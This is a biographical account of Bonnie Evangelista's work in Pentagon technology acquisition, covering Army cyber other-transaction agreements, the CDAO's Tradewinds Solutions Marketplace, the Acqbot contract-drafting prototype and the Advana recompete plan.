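# Bonnie Evangelista's career in US defense acquisition, up to and through the Chief Digital and AI Office

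## How the Pentagon buys technology, and Evangelista's work before 2021

Bonnie Evangelista is a US government procurement official known for her work on faster ways to buy software and artificial intelligence for the military. She worked on Army cyber defense, joined the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) and co-founded its purchasing program, Tradewinds. She was later acting head of acquisition at the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). Acquisition is the process by which the government defines a need, buys something to meet it and manages what it bought. Contracting is the part of that process in which the legal agreement is made.

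Few of the dates in Evangelista's career are firm. In the list below, "reported" marks a date with a direct source, and "inferred" marks a date worked out from other evidence.

- First work for federal agencies: between 2007 and 2009 (inferred). The first employer is unknown.
- Procurement analyst, Army Contracting Command–Rock Island: in post by October 2019 (reported). The start date is unknown.
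- Deputy product lead, Applied Cyber Technologies, an Army cyber office: on its staff by January 2021 (reported), having moved there after October 2019 (inferred).
- JAIC and Tradewinds: from 2021 (inferred).
- Acting deputy for acquisition, CDAO: from February 2024 (reported), and gone by spring 2025 (inferred). The exact date of departure is unknown.
- Senior advisor for acquisition policy, Office of the Assistant Secretary of War: in post by February 2026 (inferred).

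The last title comes from GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Leaders Must Give 'Top Cover' for Risk-Taking, DOW Official Says*, which reports on a February luncheon talk. The year is inferred from the name Department of War, which came into use for the Department of Defense in late 2025.

The CDAO is largely a continuation of the JAIC, which the department created in June 2018 to speed up the use of AI across the armed forces. In 2022 the department merged the JAIC with its chief data officer's staff and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists, to form the CDAO.

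### Who buys, and why it takes so long

A military purchase starts when users, such as the soldiers who defend Army networks, find that they lack a tool. The Army writes that need down as a requirement. Bold (2020), in *Newest Army AL&T magazine quest*, quoted the Army's acquisition chief, Bruce Jette, describing the requirement as "what we want to accomplish." A program manager then takes on the requirement, with a budget and a schedule, and stays responsible for the product after delivery. But only a contracting officer, a specialist with written authority to commit government money, can sign the contract, and contracting officers usually work for a separate command. In Evangelista's Army years, the program staff were at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, and the contracting command was at Rock Island Arsenal, Illinois.

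The handovers take time and sometimes distort the original request. *Forging the Army's cyber defense* (Summey, 2019) quotes Joe Kobsar, then director of Applied Cyber Technologies, complaining that a soldier's request has been "transformed into this entirely new creature" by the time it is written down, because people along the way keep adding to it.

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US government contracts. Staff research the market, write a purchasing strategy and have it reviewed by lawyers, policy staff and an official who protects competition. Then they publish a request for proposals, evaluate companies' responses against published criteria and sign a contract. Katie Crompton Silvis, head of Rock Island's cyber contracting branch, told the U.S. Army that awarding a contract typically takes 18 months and delivery another 12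 to 18. According to Federal News Network, her customer, the Army's cyber program office, estimated that defensive technology changes every 90 days, so a tool bought at the usual pace would arrive ten or more generations late.

The FAR itself does not require 18 months, though. In 2018 Congress gave the Army 90 days to award contracts in a pilot program for software, and Rock Island ran two competitions under the FAR, each for a product valued at $50 million. Approval came on August 18. The staff finished the paperwork on October 2 and released the solicitations the next day, when half of the 90 days had already passed. Bidding closed on October 18 and 22. The staff kept written technical proposals to a minimum and had companies present in person instead, and both awards were ready within the limit. Much of the delay in purchasing is time that documents spend waiting for approval. On another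 purchase, the branch got a justification for limiting competition signed in two hours instead of the usual two weeks by having everyone who had to approve it work together.

### The other transaction

An other transaction (OT) is a legally binding agreement, often for a prototype, that is not a standard contract and is largely exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The Pentagon may use one for a prototype when, for instance, a non-traditional vendor has a significant role in the work. A non-traditional vendor is, roughly, a company that has done no defense work under the full federal cost-accounting rules in the past year. Established defense contractors can also take part, typically by paying a share of the cost.

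Summey described how the Army's cyber buyers used these agreements, and the U.S. Army's *Strategic IT team increasing efficiency in their requirements* covers how evaluators handle the offers. The steps compare with those of a FAR competition as follows.

| Step | FAR contract | Other transaction |
|---|---|---|
| State the need | The buyer prescribes what the product shall do | The buyer describes a problem and invites answers |
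| Talk to companies | Staff keep every bidder at arm's length | Staff can refine an idea with a company and introduce it to others |
| Collect offers | Companies write formal proposals | Companies send white papers, charts or fact sheets |
| Choose | Evaluators grade proposals against published criteria | Evaluators sift papers with a simple matrix, then hear pitches or try the product |
| Sign | A contracting officer signs a contract with the FAR's standard clauses | An agreements officer signs terms that the parties have negotiated |
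| Hear objections | A losing bidder can protest the choice to the Government Accountability Office | That office generally reviews only whether the agency could lawfully use an OT |

OTs save time mostly by skipping requirements that exist for a reason. Lt. Col. Scott Helmore, a product manager in the cyber program, told Federal News Network about a purchase that was held up for 30 days because the company had not completed federal equal-opportunity requirements. An OT could waive that step, which would save the 30 days but remove a check on the contractor. Crompton Silvis made a similar point about performance. A FAR contract has to be prescriptive so that the government can say whether it succeeded. An OT frees the company to show what its product can do, but gives the buyer a less precise standard for judging the result.

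The arm's-length rule is the hardest to judge. Helmore told Summey that under the FAR "you can't tell one contractor about another contractor," and that the Forge, the program's workshop at Fort Belvoir, often did. Its staff paired a company that had good hardware with one that had the missing software, and the pair won a production contract. Such introductions are plainly useful to the Army, but less clearly fair to a third company that could have supplied the software but wasn't introduced. The arm's-length rule exists to protect companies in that position.

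### Education and early posts

Little is on record about Evangelista before 2019. According to a podcast description, she studied at Virginia Tech and did cost analysis for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Both details remain unconfirmed, because her official biographies list neither a degree nor any employer before the Army. The biographies do mention civilian agencies, which would fit the TSA work.

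Sources differ on the length of Evangelista's career. An undated CDAO biography credits Evangelista with 15 years of "supporting Federal civilian and DoD agencies." The same text appears in the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Bonnie Evangelista, Acting Deputy Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer for Acquisition*, posted on April 28, 2024, suggesting that the career began around 2009. A later speaker biography from AFCEA NOVA, a chapter of a defense technology association, gives 18 years. The job title in that biography dates it to late 2025 or early 2026, which implies a start in 2007 or 2008.

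Rounding could explain the difference. Someone who began in the autumn of 2008 would have completed 15 years by April 2024 and been in their eighteenth year by early 2026. The two counts may also cover different things, since "supporting" an agency can include working for one of its contractors.

### The Army's cyber buyers

By October 2019 Evangelista was a procurement analyst for the Rock Island command, working full time at the Forge, a former garden center next to the base bowling alley. About a dozen people from the program office, the contracting command, the Army's testers and its cyber command worked there, so that the user, the manager and the buyer of a tool could settle questions in person. Evangelista told Summey that OTs attract companies that do not normally sell to the government, and that "you don't have to be a great proposal writer" to submit an idea.

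She then moved from contracting to the program side as deputy product lead for Applied Cyber Technologies, an office created in 2018 under the program manager for Defensive Cyber Operations. The Army's Rock Island article says the Army set up the program manager's office in November 2017, while *PM Defensive Cyber Operations Aligns with Continuous Transformation* (Morgan, 2025) gives the year as 2018. Applied Cyber Technologies found, tested, bought and maintained tools for the soldiers who defend Army networks, and the CDAO later described Evangelista as leading efforts to provide the infrastructure and environments for that work. By July 2020, the product lead was Lt. Col. Peter Amara.

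The office delivered mostly software prototypes, along with portable kits of computers and security tools that a team carries to the site of an attack. In its first year, according to C4ISRNET's *US Army's defensive cyber tools office to deliver new systems* (2020), the Forge shrank a 100-pound kit to fit in an aircraft's overhead bin. A storehouse called the Armory kept the kits patched between missions and passed soldiers' feedback on them to the developers. Morgan credited OTs with the quick purchase of the first version. The kits continued beyond the prototype stage, and DVIDS's *Accelerating Defensive Cyber Operations By Leveraging Commercial Technology* dates the first issue to 2019 and the latest version to 2024.

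### COBRA, and how fast it was

The program's main OT was the Cyber Operations Broad Responsive Agreement, or COBRA. The Army signed it on July 25, 2018 (the year is inferred) with System of Systems Security, Inc., which runs a consortium of technology companies. The agreement had a ceiling of $100 million over five years, and the office aimed to complete a purchase in 30 days.

In rough outline, cyber soldiers stated a need, and the program office gave it an urgency code ranging from 72 hours to 45 days. The office sent the problem to the consortium, whose members responded with short papers. Testers, contracting staff, users and the program manager then met in one room and voted on the responses. The consortium was legally the prime contractor and each winning company its subcontractor, so the consortium handled the daily administration. In one contest, which it called the Coliseum, the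 Army narrowed 160 submissions to 90 oral pitches and made 10 awards on the spot, all within seven days.

Evangelista's part in creating COBRA is unknown. Summey credited the Forge and the Rock Island command with setting it up, and quoted Evangelista only on the advantages of OTs. When COBRA was new, Federal News Network interviewed Crompton Silvis, an agreements officer.

Rock Island said that COBRA could produce an award within 30 to 60 days of receiving a requirement. Army AL&T's *Shaping Army Acquisition* (2021) reported that in 2019 Applied Cyber Technologies awarded 12 software prototypes for $12.8 million, a little over $1 million each, with an average lead time of four to six months. The magazine gave no starting point for that measure and did not tie all 12 awards to COBRA, so the two timelines may not be directly comparable. Still, four to six months is probably the better guide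 to ordinary practice. That is much longer than 30 days but much shorter than 18 months, although a $1 million prototype should be quicker to buy than a full program.

COBRA was also a modest part of the Army's cyber buying. Its ceiling, spread evenly, came to $20 million a year, while the U.S. Army's *Defensive CYBER Tool Development* (2019) lists $33.8 million for developing defensive cyber tools in fiscal 2019 and a request for $62.3 million the following year. The Army also continued to use conventional purchasing. Daigle (2019), in *Defensive cyber operations accord signed between U.S. Army and Intelligent Waves*, reported a five-year blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement for repeat orders, for the same mission.

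### Testing before buying

In 2020 the office tried to shorten the process further with DRUID, an automated system for building, security-scanning and testing software. Litvok (2020) reported in *ACT's Developmental DRUID Technology Aims to Change the Game* that the office awarded the DRUID contract through an OT within 90 days. Before any award, a vendor loaded its product into DRUID, and the Army could see whether it worked with existing systems and where it broke. In the first round, 22 vendors delivered working versions in under a week. Army AL&T dated that round to the summer of 2019, but DRUID was still unfinished in June 2020, so the summer of 2020 is more likely.

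The vendors did this integration work at their own expense for a chance at an award. This saved the Army a lot of money, but small companies, which were among those the OTs were supposed to attract, risked never being paid for their work. The Army had at least moved its product demonstrations online during the pandemic, which spared vendors the cost of traveling to Fort Belvoir.

AFCEA NOVA credits Evangelista with leading the introduction of automated software development and security testing in the Army's defensive cyber program. That work sounds very much like DRUID, but the Army's articles about DRUID do not mention her, so the connection is an inference.

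Her name does appear on an essay about the office's methods. Christ (2021), in *Applied Cyber Technologies Wins Prestigious Acquisition Writing Award*, reported that Evangelista and Fianna Litvok, the office's communications lead, had won an Army prize in the acquisition reform category, announced on January 4, 2021. They called the essay "Evolutionary Acquisition," a Pentagon term that DAU's *Evolutionary Acquisition* defines as delivering a capability in usable increments and planning from the start to improve it. Entries closed in September 2020, so the essay dates from when DRUID was taking shape. The announcement is also the last dated record of Evangelista in the Army office before she moved to the JAIC.

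## Joining the Joint AI Center and building Tradewinds, 2021 to 2023

Evangelista probably joined the JAIC in May 2021. Collaboration.AI's *Digital Footprint Assessment*, a consultant's report from about mid-2023, includes a copy of Evangelista's LinkedIn profile, which lists senior procurement analyst at the JAIC from May 2021 and Tradewind execution lead at the CDAO from June 2022. Both dates are self-reported, but they fit the other evidence. Evangelista was still in the Army cyber office in January 2021, and the official CDAO biography gives that job as the one immediately before.

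In October 2022, the magazine *Contract Management* published an article by Evangelista (2022) with an author note that gave two titles, senior procurement analyst and "Tradewind Manager." By December the title in print was Tradewind execution lead, and Second Front's podcast page, *Pioneering the Path to Quicker Deals with Bonnie Evangelista* (2023), still used it the following May. The magazine's author note also confirms that Evangelista earned two bachelor's degrees from Virginia Tech, in political science and Spanish, and then an MBA from Liberty University.

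### Which founding

Tradewinds started twice, and the evidence links Evangelista to the second start. The CDAO biography, however, calls Evangelista "one of the original founders" of Tradewinds.

The JAIC was describing the program by December 2020. On January 20, 2021, the center and the Army's Rock Island contracting command awarded an OT to the Indiana Innovation Institute (IN3), a nonprofit, to set up and manage a faster way of buying AI (JAIC, 2021). The announcement quotes William Roberts, the JAIC's chief of acquisition, but does not mention Evangelista, who arrived about four months later, according to LinkedIn. Evangelista had worked for the Rock Island command and may have been involved earlier, but nothing on record shows it. Dave Angeletti was a public face of the program before Evangelista. AFCEA's *Tradewind Gusts for New AI Projects*, an undated report from the JAIC period,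 names Angeletti as director of the Tradewinds "ecosystem."

The second start was the Solutions Marketplace, a catalog of vendors' pitch videos, which CDAO's *Tradewinds* dates to November 2022. Evangelista has a strong claim to be called a co-founder if Tradewinds is counted from then. The October 2022 article explained the design before the catalog opened, and AFCEA NOVA links the co-founding of Tradewinds to the Marketplace. In the foreword to Tradewinds' *Year in Review FY2024*, Evangelista dated the whole "Tradewinds experiment" to November 2022. The word "original" is harder to defend, because the name, the founding agreement and a first year of purchases all came earlier.

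### From white papers to a catalog

Early Tradewinds looked a lot like COBRA, the Army's cyber buying agreement. Officials posted a problem, companies answered it, and Angeletti's target was 30 to 60 days from announcement to award. Jane Pinelis, the JAIC's testing chief, said at an online forum that the whole department would be able to order through it, Federal News Network reported. In August 2022 the CDAO planned to meet companies at an event near Quantico, Virginia, and choose pilot projects there instead of exchanging papers. FedScoop's *DOD trying new approach for Tradewind AI initiative* reported that the office was also adapting a purchasing model from cyber defense for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. FedScoop did not say whose model it was, though Evangelista had come from the Army's cyber program the year before.

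Choosing a winner took too much work, even outside the FAR. In the October article, Evangelista wrote that the team had been designing a custom purchasing strategy for every customer, and that technical experts were reading large batches of white papers to find the one or two ideas a customer liked.

The Marketplace reversed the order by having companies pitch first. Experts judge each pitch once, and any buyer in the department can use the result. The CDAO released a draft for comment in August 2022, with IN3 as marketplace manager, and opened the catalog three months later.

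This works legally because the competition takes place before the buyer gets involved. The CDAO keeps a public call open to vendors, and a panel assesses every entry against criteria set in advance. Evangelista designed the process to satisfy the competition rules for research contracts, prototype OTs and a newer procedure for commercial products, so a buyer can choose among several kinds of agreement. The drawback is that vendors compete against a standard rather than against each other for a particular job, so two rival products can both pass and a buyer may pick one without comparing them.

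### One vendor's route

Macro Solutions, which uses AI to modernize old code, is the best-documented case, though the account comes from the company and Tradewinds. The company attended a webinar about the Marketplace and then submitted a five-minute video. A video saves a small firm the cost of a formal proposal, but it also favors firms that present well and provides less evidence than a trial in the Army's DRUID system did.

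Macro Solutions heard within five days that its video was under assessment, and three weeks later the video was Awardable. Panels of experts from government, universities and industry assess submissions every month, using a published rubric for technical merit, relevance and potential impact. Every later buyer can use the same panel's assessment, which is probably the largest saving in the process. But the panels judge a pitch and don't test the product. When the CDAO tested five AI development platforms on the same data and computing resources, the comparison took ten months.

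A vendor whose video fails can ask for feedback and submit again. Tradewinds held 269 individual advice sessions for buyers and vendors in fiscal 2024. The sessions make the process easier for newcomers, although some of the advice seems to have improved vendors' pitches rather than their products. One vendor praised an adviser whose suggestions matched what a sales coach had recommended.

An Air Force buyer contacted Macro Solutions within days of the listing. Anyone with a government or military email address can search the catalog by keyword or subject. Tradewinds' *Customer Handbook* (2024) explains that a buyer can also request the assessment package, which contains the panel's scores and comments. The package replaces much of the usual market research and technical evaluation.

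Awardable status does not guarantee a buyer, and a company may still have to persuade customers to use the Marketplace as well as to buy its product. Research Innovations had a military planning product called PRIISM in the catalog but had not won a Marketplace contract when Tradewinds published its review. Michelle Adams, the company's vice president for contracts, was planning "a roadshow of sorts" to explain the Marketplace to potential customers.

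The buyer then negotiates price and terms, which Awardable status does not settle. The buyer does not have to write a justification for dealing with a single company, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *Defense Department's Updated Procurement Process Allows Quicker Access* (2023), and so does not have to wait for signatures on one. But a buyer who has already chosen one product presumably has less bargaining power than a buyer with several bids. A contracting officer also has to be willing to rely on other people's evaluation. Tradewinds' *Acquisition Guide* (2025) sets out the options for contracting officers, from simple purchase orders to OTs.

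Macro Solutions got its Air Force contract. The published account omits the contract's value and the length of the negotiation, so readers can't tell from it how long the whole process took.

The method may help most with small contracts. Gladstone AI signed one with the Air Force for $50,000 in late 2022. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, wrote that the company built five generative AI applications in a few months and threw away the first two. He thought a conventional contract would have tied both sides to a product before either knew what users needed. His argument is sensible, since buyers can afford more failures when each one costs less, though he was a satisfied vendor writing in the program's own publication.

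### Evangelista's case for the Marketplace

In a December 12, 2022, Defense News commentary, *An open call to the visionaries in government to change DoD culture*, Evangelista argued that faster contracting was only one step because the Defense Department's culture was also holding back new technology. As evidence, she cited two officials who had left in frustration: Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's chief software officer, and Michael Brown, head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military.

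Evangelista asked officials to drop security policies that tolerate no risk, intellectual property demands that conflict with privately developed products, and box-checking for policies that "no one even understands." The Marketplace was supposed to show that they could instead "just find a solution and buy it."

The point about culture has some support, since Rock Island had shown that it could buy quickly under the ordinary FAR. The point about intellectual property is weaker. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes a disaster-damage tool whose output the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share with state partners because the agency had not obtained the necessary data rights at the start. A buyer who gives up rights to close a deal quickly may need them later. "Just find a solution and buy it" also oversells the Marketplace,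 as Research Innovations' experience shows.

### Acqbot

The Marketplace shortened the competition, but buyers still had to write documents. Acqbot was an attempt to automate that writing. Evangelista described the prototype at a federal technology conference on February 8, 2023. MeriTalk's *DoD Testing AI Tech to Help With Contract Writing* covered the conference, and Cooper (2023) reported her remarks two days after she spoke, in *DOD Embraces AI Bot Innovation to Modernize Contracting Process*.

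Acqbot was meant to draft a problem statement, and then a call to industry, from a descriptive title entered by the user. Evangelista hoped that companies would eventually respond inside the same system and that the AI would generate the contract. She said in DefenseScoop's *AI bot developed to help Defense Department write contracts faster* that a person reviews the text at every point. According to Federal News Network's *DoD builds AI tool to speed up 'antiquated process' for contract writing*, the tool makes no contracting decisions, and the CDAO was setting up its own contracting shop, which Evangelista expected to lead.

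Human review matters because each document builds on the one before, and a mistake in the problem statement can carry through to the contract. Software could distort a soldier's request faster than the Army's paperwork had.

By autumn 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory had approval to run Acqbot on systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. Tradewinds described the tool both as having reached "full-scale production" and as moving into an experimental phase. The second description is more believable, since the evaluation in real purchasing offices was still to come. *AcqBot*, a one-page CDAO flyer, says users work "400% faster," which would literally mean five times the speed, but the figure is best read as advertising.

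### Results to September 2024

By September 2024 vendors had made 967 submissions to the Marketplace, and 395 solutions, or 41%, had become Awardable. Tradewinds also reported more than $200 million in awards, 88% of them to non-traditional vendors, and an average procurement administrative lead time (PALT) of 51 days.

The number of contracts is unclear. In the foreword to the review, Evangelista wrote that 32 contracts had been awarded, but the summary a page later gives 32 as the number of organizations making awards. They can't both be right, because the CDAO alone made at least two awards, to the polling company Morning Consult and the software company MetroStar, so 32 organizations would have awarded more than 32 contracts. The table compares the first reading with a made-up case in which each organization signed three contracts.

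| | 32 contracts | 32 organizations, three contracts each |
|---|---|---|
| Total contracts | 32 | 96 |
| Average value, on $200 million | $6.25 million | $2.1 million |
| Largest possible share of the 395 Awardable solutions with a sale | 8% | 24% |

A one-in-twelve chance is very different from one in four for a vendor deciding whether to make a video. The 88% is weak evidence for the lower count, since 28 of 32 is 87.5%, but many other totals would also produce a percentage that rounds to 88%.

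Tradewinds applied the 88% figure to awards in some places, and to money or winning companies in others. Eighty-eight percent of the money would be $176 million, but 88% of the awards could be worth much less if the other 12% included a few large contracts. A large company can also pass the legal test for "non-traditional."

The 51-day figure is the hardest to use because Tradewinds did not say when the count started. Agencies usually measure PALT from solicitation to award, but that definition can't apply here because the Marketplace's solicitation is a standing call that opened in 2022. The count most likely starts when a buyer asks for a particular product. If so, it leaves out the time the buyer spent searching and the panel's assessment, which took about 26 days for Macro Solutions. Leaving out the assessment is reasonable for a buyer, since it is finished before the buyer arrives, but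 a vendor would have to add that time.

Tradewinds also did not publish an average for similar purchases made another way, so there is no baseline. Fifty-one days is within the program's goal of 30 to 60. It is also well below the four to six months that Evangelista's old Army office averaged for prototypes in 2019 and the 18 months typical at Rock Island, but those purchases were probably timed from an earlier starting point and may have been harder to make. The best single example is a Palantir contract for an Air Force operations center in Korea, which took 37 days, but that was for existing commercial software. The Marketplace is very likely faster than an ordinary competition, but the published numbers aren't enough to work out by how much.

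### Awards and outside assessments

The National Contract Management Association (NCMA) gave Tradewinds and a related project, TryAI, its 2022 innovation award, according to NCMA's *Smarter AI Acquisition*. The award was for the earlier version of Tradewinds, since Evangelista was already writing about it before the Marketplace opened. She received a team excellence award from the federal Chief Acquisition Officers Council in 2023 and a leadership award from GovTech Connects in 2024 for building faster routes into the department. Tradewinds won "Innovative Program of the Year" at the 2024 FORUM Innovation Awards. The Army also honored Stephanie Wilson of the Rock Island command for her work on the Marketplace.

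There is much less independent evaluation. GAO noted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that Tradewinds' guides warned buyers to consider intellectual property and data rights, which private companies also treat as important. It criticized the Defense Department for having no department-wide guidance on buying AI. GAO also reported that the department expected dozens of awards through Tradewinds that fiscal year, but it did not test whether the program saved time.

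GAO's 2026 review mentions Tradewinds only briefly and concludes that it is too soon to tell which ways of buying AI work best. GAO found that the Pentagon, like three other agencies, was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, which makes it hard to judge Tradewinds, a program billed as an experiment. It also warned that when vendors introduce a product before an agency has defined its need, the agency may leave out contract terms that protect it from rising costs or declining performance. GAO did not direct that warning at the Marketplace, but buying from a catalog also starts with the product and seems to carry the same risk.

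### The Marketplace in 2026

In April 2024 the Pentagon was still trying to move the Marketplace "out of the proof of concept phase," according to Nextgov's *DOD is looking to grow its marketplace for speedy acquisitions* (2024). That September, Platform One, an Air Force software organization, opened its own marketplace on the same model. The original has continued under CDAO's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace* (2025), a revised call for videos that took effect on September 1, 2025, with the Applied Research Institute as marketplace manager.

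New products were still becoming Awardable in the second half of 2026. *HII GRIMM, VIPER Earn CDAO Tradewinds 'Awardable' Status* (Edwards, 2026) reported two from the large defense contractor HII in July, and *NT Concepts' PLANK Earns Dual Tradewinds 'Awardable' Status* (Edwards, 2026) reported another company's data platform in September. Neither announcement was of a sale, but vendors, including big established ones, evidently still think a listing is worth having.

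## Running acquisition at the Chief Digital and AI Office, and the posts that followed

In early 2023 Evangelista expected to lead the CDAO's new contracting shop. By that November Quentin McCoy was head of contracting activity, the official who answers for an organization's contracts, and Evangelista was working on policy. CDAO's *Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office Procurement Forum*, an account of a meeting with companies in Arlington, Virginia, on November 30, gives her title as "Acquisitions Policy Director." An undated CDAO flyer for her podcast gives her almost the same title and probably comes from around the same time. She seems to have kept the Tradewinds job, since the office still called her its Tradewinds execution lead two months after the meeting.

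On January 31, 2024, a CDAO spokesperson confirmed that Sharothi Pikar, the office's first deputy for acquisition, would start a new job the next day and that Evangelista would act in her place, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO's top acquisition executive departs*. Pikar became a senior adviser to Radha Plumb, then the Pentagon's deputy under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The CDAO spokesperson said Pikar would lead a review of acquisition policy across the department, but a Pentagon spokesman told DefenseScoop on February 6 that this was wrong and that the details of her role were still open. Plumb took over the CDAO in April and became Evangelista's boss.

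### The job and its powers

Pikar's official CDAO biography is the best description of the post. She was the senior procurement executive, responsible for buying all of the office's data, analytics and AI products. She was also its milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a defense program may move from one phase to the next, typically from concept to prototype to production. She made that decision for all of the office's research, development and acquisition, with an annual budget of about $685 million.

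It would be easy to assume that Evangelista inherited all of this. Her own CDAO biography supports only part of it.

| | Pikar | Evangelista |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Deputy, in the Senior Executive Service | Acting deputy, outside the Senior Executive Service when she took over |
| Acquisition executive | Yes | In the heading of her biography, but not in the text |
| Approval of programs at milestones | Yes, for the whole office | Not stated |
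| Annual budget | About $685 million | Not stated |
| Work described | Buying all the office's data, analytics and AI products | Designing a faster way to buy them, through Tradewinds |

DefenseScoop reported that, with Pikar gone, only the head of the office, Craig Martell, and his deputy, Margaret Palmieri, belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the government's civilian managers. By that account, Evangelista was not a member. An acting official ordinarily exercises the powers of the post, and the heading of the biography suggests that Evangelista did. But Martell or Plumb could have kept the largest approvals, and nothing on record shows whether either did.

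The $685 million figure may have been well out of date by the time Evangelista took over, since Pikar's biography is undated and the CDAO told companies at the November 2023 forum that its budget had doubled in the past year. The figure is best read as the size of the programs the deputy oversaw, because Congress and the department had already decided what most of the money was for.

### An office short of leaders

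Evangelista took over a senior post while other senior staff were leaving the office. Katie Savage, who ran its digital services, and Joe Larson, who led its algorithmic warfare work, had left in the preceding months. Pikar's exit brought the number of vacant Senior Executive Service posts to three. An internal review had found that employees were deeply dissatisfied with how the office was run, and the office's leaders were trying to repair morale.

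The CDAO promised to start looking for a permanent successor to Pikar within weeks, but Evangelista was still signing as acting deputy in the autumn. GovCIO Media later omitted "acting" when it called her the former deputy, but her official CDAO biography includes the word.

Evangelista was acting deputy for acquisition in late April 2024, and by September 18 her title had expanded to acting deputy for acquisition and assurance. Assurance generally means the testing and evidence that show a system is fit to use. An organization chart from CDAO (2025), dated February 13, puts an assurance unit under the acquisition deputy, next to units for managing acquisitions and for experimenting with new ways to buy. It puts Responsible AI under the deputy for policy. The chart names no people, and no public account describes what Evangelista did on assurance.

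### The Advana plan

Her part in the Advana contract is much better documented. Advana, the department's main data and analytics platform, began in the chief financial officer's unit, where officials needed figures from thousands of business systems that could not exchange data. In June 2021 the consulting firm Booz Allen won a five-year, $647 million contract to expand it, so the CDAO had until about mid-2026 to arrange a replacement without interrupting the service.

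On September 18, 2024, Plumb announced the replacement at an industry event in Virginia, and Evangelista and two colleagues explained it to reporters. DefenseScoop's *CDAO unveils new 10-year, $15B Advana recompete plan* (2024) described a set of indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts worth up to $15 billion over ten years. Several companies would hold these contracts, which set terms and a maximum value at the start and let the government place orders later as needs come up. MeriTalk gave the arrangement's name as the Advancing AI Multiple Award Contract.

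Evangelista argued that nobody could predict what technology the platform would need, so the contracts had to leave room for it. She also wanted companies to know that "you don't have to do everything." A firm that did a single piece of the platform well could win a contract, so she could not say how many companies would be involved. Garrett Berntsen, the deputy for mission analytics, said the plan would also let companies join or leave later, because a closed list would leave the department with the same companies ten years on. He gave the example of OpenAI, which he said had not existed six years earlier. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so he was off by a few years, but a list drawn up in 2014 would still have missed it.

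The $15 billion ceiling averages $1.5 billion a year, nearly twelve times the yearly value of the Booz Allen contract and more than twice the budget in Pikar's biography. A ceiling is only the most the government may order, so actual orders could have been far lower. Its size mainly shows that the CDAO expected the rest of the department to buy through the arrangement too.

The plan took the Marketplace's idea of letting companies in before anyone has a specific order for them and applied it on a much larger scale. It had a drawback that the Marketplace mostly avoids. When one contractor runs a platform, that contractor has to make the parts work together. With many suppliers, the government has to do this, and the CDAO was planning technical changes to take more direct control of the platform. The department would have needed enough skilled engineers of its own, and the CDAO was already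 short of leaders. In September 2024 the office was still collecting comments from industry, and Evangelista had left by the following spring, so the plan is mainly evidence of her thinking rather than her results.

### Speed, security and the use of AI

Throughout her time as acting deputy, Evangelista talked about buying AI and using it in procurement. Her longest interview was with Michael Keegan of the IBM Center for The Business of Government, a public management research center. The center's *Accelerating Tech Procurement in DOD* (2024) gives a broadcast date of August 12, 2024, but Keegan wrote about the conversation on May 2, so they must have recorded it by then.

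Keegan's article *Insights from Bonnie Evangelista, Acting Chief Digital and AI Officer for Acquisition* (IBM Center for The Business of Government, 2024) paraphrases Evangelista and never quotes her. By his account, she thought that conventional contracting put compliance first and moved too slowly for modern technology. She wanted the department to adopt new products quickly while ensuring they were secure and reliable. She also thought that AI could take over repetitive paperwork, analyze large amounts of data and help officials decide what to buy, and that leaders had to champion it. Keegan also discusses two obstacles, data security and resistance from staff, but mostly in his own voice, so it is hard to know how much of that passage came from her.

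According to Keegan, Evangelista also said that Tradewinds lets the government see tangible results before it commits any money. That overstates what the Marketplace offers, since a buyer there sees only a pitch and a panel's opinion of it. The description fits the Army's DRUID system much better, because DRUID ran vendors' software before an award.

The article treats AI risk almost entirely as a matter of privacy and security. It does not discuss what happens when a system gives wrong answers, fails in the field or behaves in a way its buyer did not intend. Those risks partly concern the buyer, because the government can use the contract to require testing and specify what the company must do if the product fails. Evangelista's organization paid some attention to them. Tradewinds invited pitches on AI assurance and responsible AI, among other subjects, and offered buyers a standing agreement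 for testing and evaluation (Tradewinds, 2024). But offering these for purchase doesn't amount to a public position on how dangerous AI might be or how cautious a buyer should be.

Evangelista interviewed officials and company founders on the podcast *Defense Mavericks* until at least mid-2024. The show notes give topics more often than conclusions, so the podcast reveals less about her opinions than its length would suggest. She discussed how to get commercial technology to soldiers, and how to pay for it, with Casey Perley, director of the Army Applications Laboratory. With Emma Bates, founder of the software company Cachai, she discussed why a startup with both civilian and military customers should not pursue the government first. A roundtable on AI covered governance and "how to cheat time in procurement." Another guest was Will Roper, a former Air Force acquisition chief who had gone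 on to run a company. The guests give the show practical detail, but several of them stood to gain from faster military buying. The show was also aimed at people who already wanted change, and its flyer promises listeners an "unfair advantage" from new technology.

In her foreword to the Tradewinds review, Evangelista wrote that the Marketplace grew from the hypothesis that industry has more solutions than the department has problems. She also described an "AI Acquisition Playground," a collection of experimental tools for purchasing staff to try, on the theory that the people closest to a problem have the best ideas for solving it. She wanted to respond to resistance by bringing willing people together, in a council of government users of Tradewinds and a network called the Uncynic Society, and letting them spread the methods.

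The playground is a sensible way to introduce AI to cautious staff, since they can learn where a tool fails before they rely on it. The hypothesis about solutions is weaker, because a surplus of products does not mean that any of them fits a particular unit's need. Buyers using a catalog still have to test the products to find out.

In the foreword Evangelista insisted that Acqbot, the AI writing tool, was meant to disrupt the way people worked and not to "automate existing yet imperfect processes." In 2026 she likewise told an audience that AI should help staff "reimagine the workflow." Acqbot is an awkward example of this good principle, because it drafts the same documents that purchasing staff were already writing by hand. Making some of those documents unnecessary would have been closer to what she described, and the Marketplace arguably did more of that without AI.

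### Leaving the office

Evangelista left the CDAO between autumn 2024 and spring 2025, most likely in early 2025. She was still acting deputy when she signed the Tradewinds foreword, which accompanies figures from September 2024. DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*, published after April 14, 2025, calls her the "former acting deputy" and lists her among the departures of recent months.

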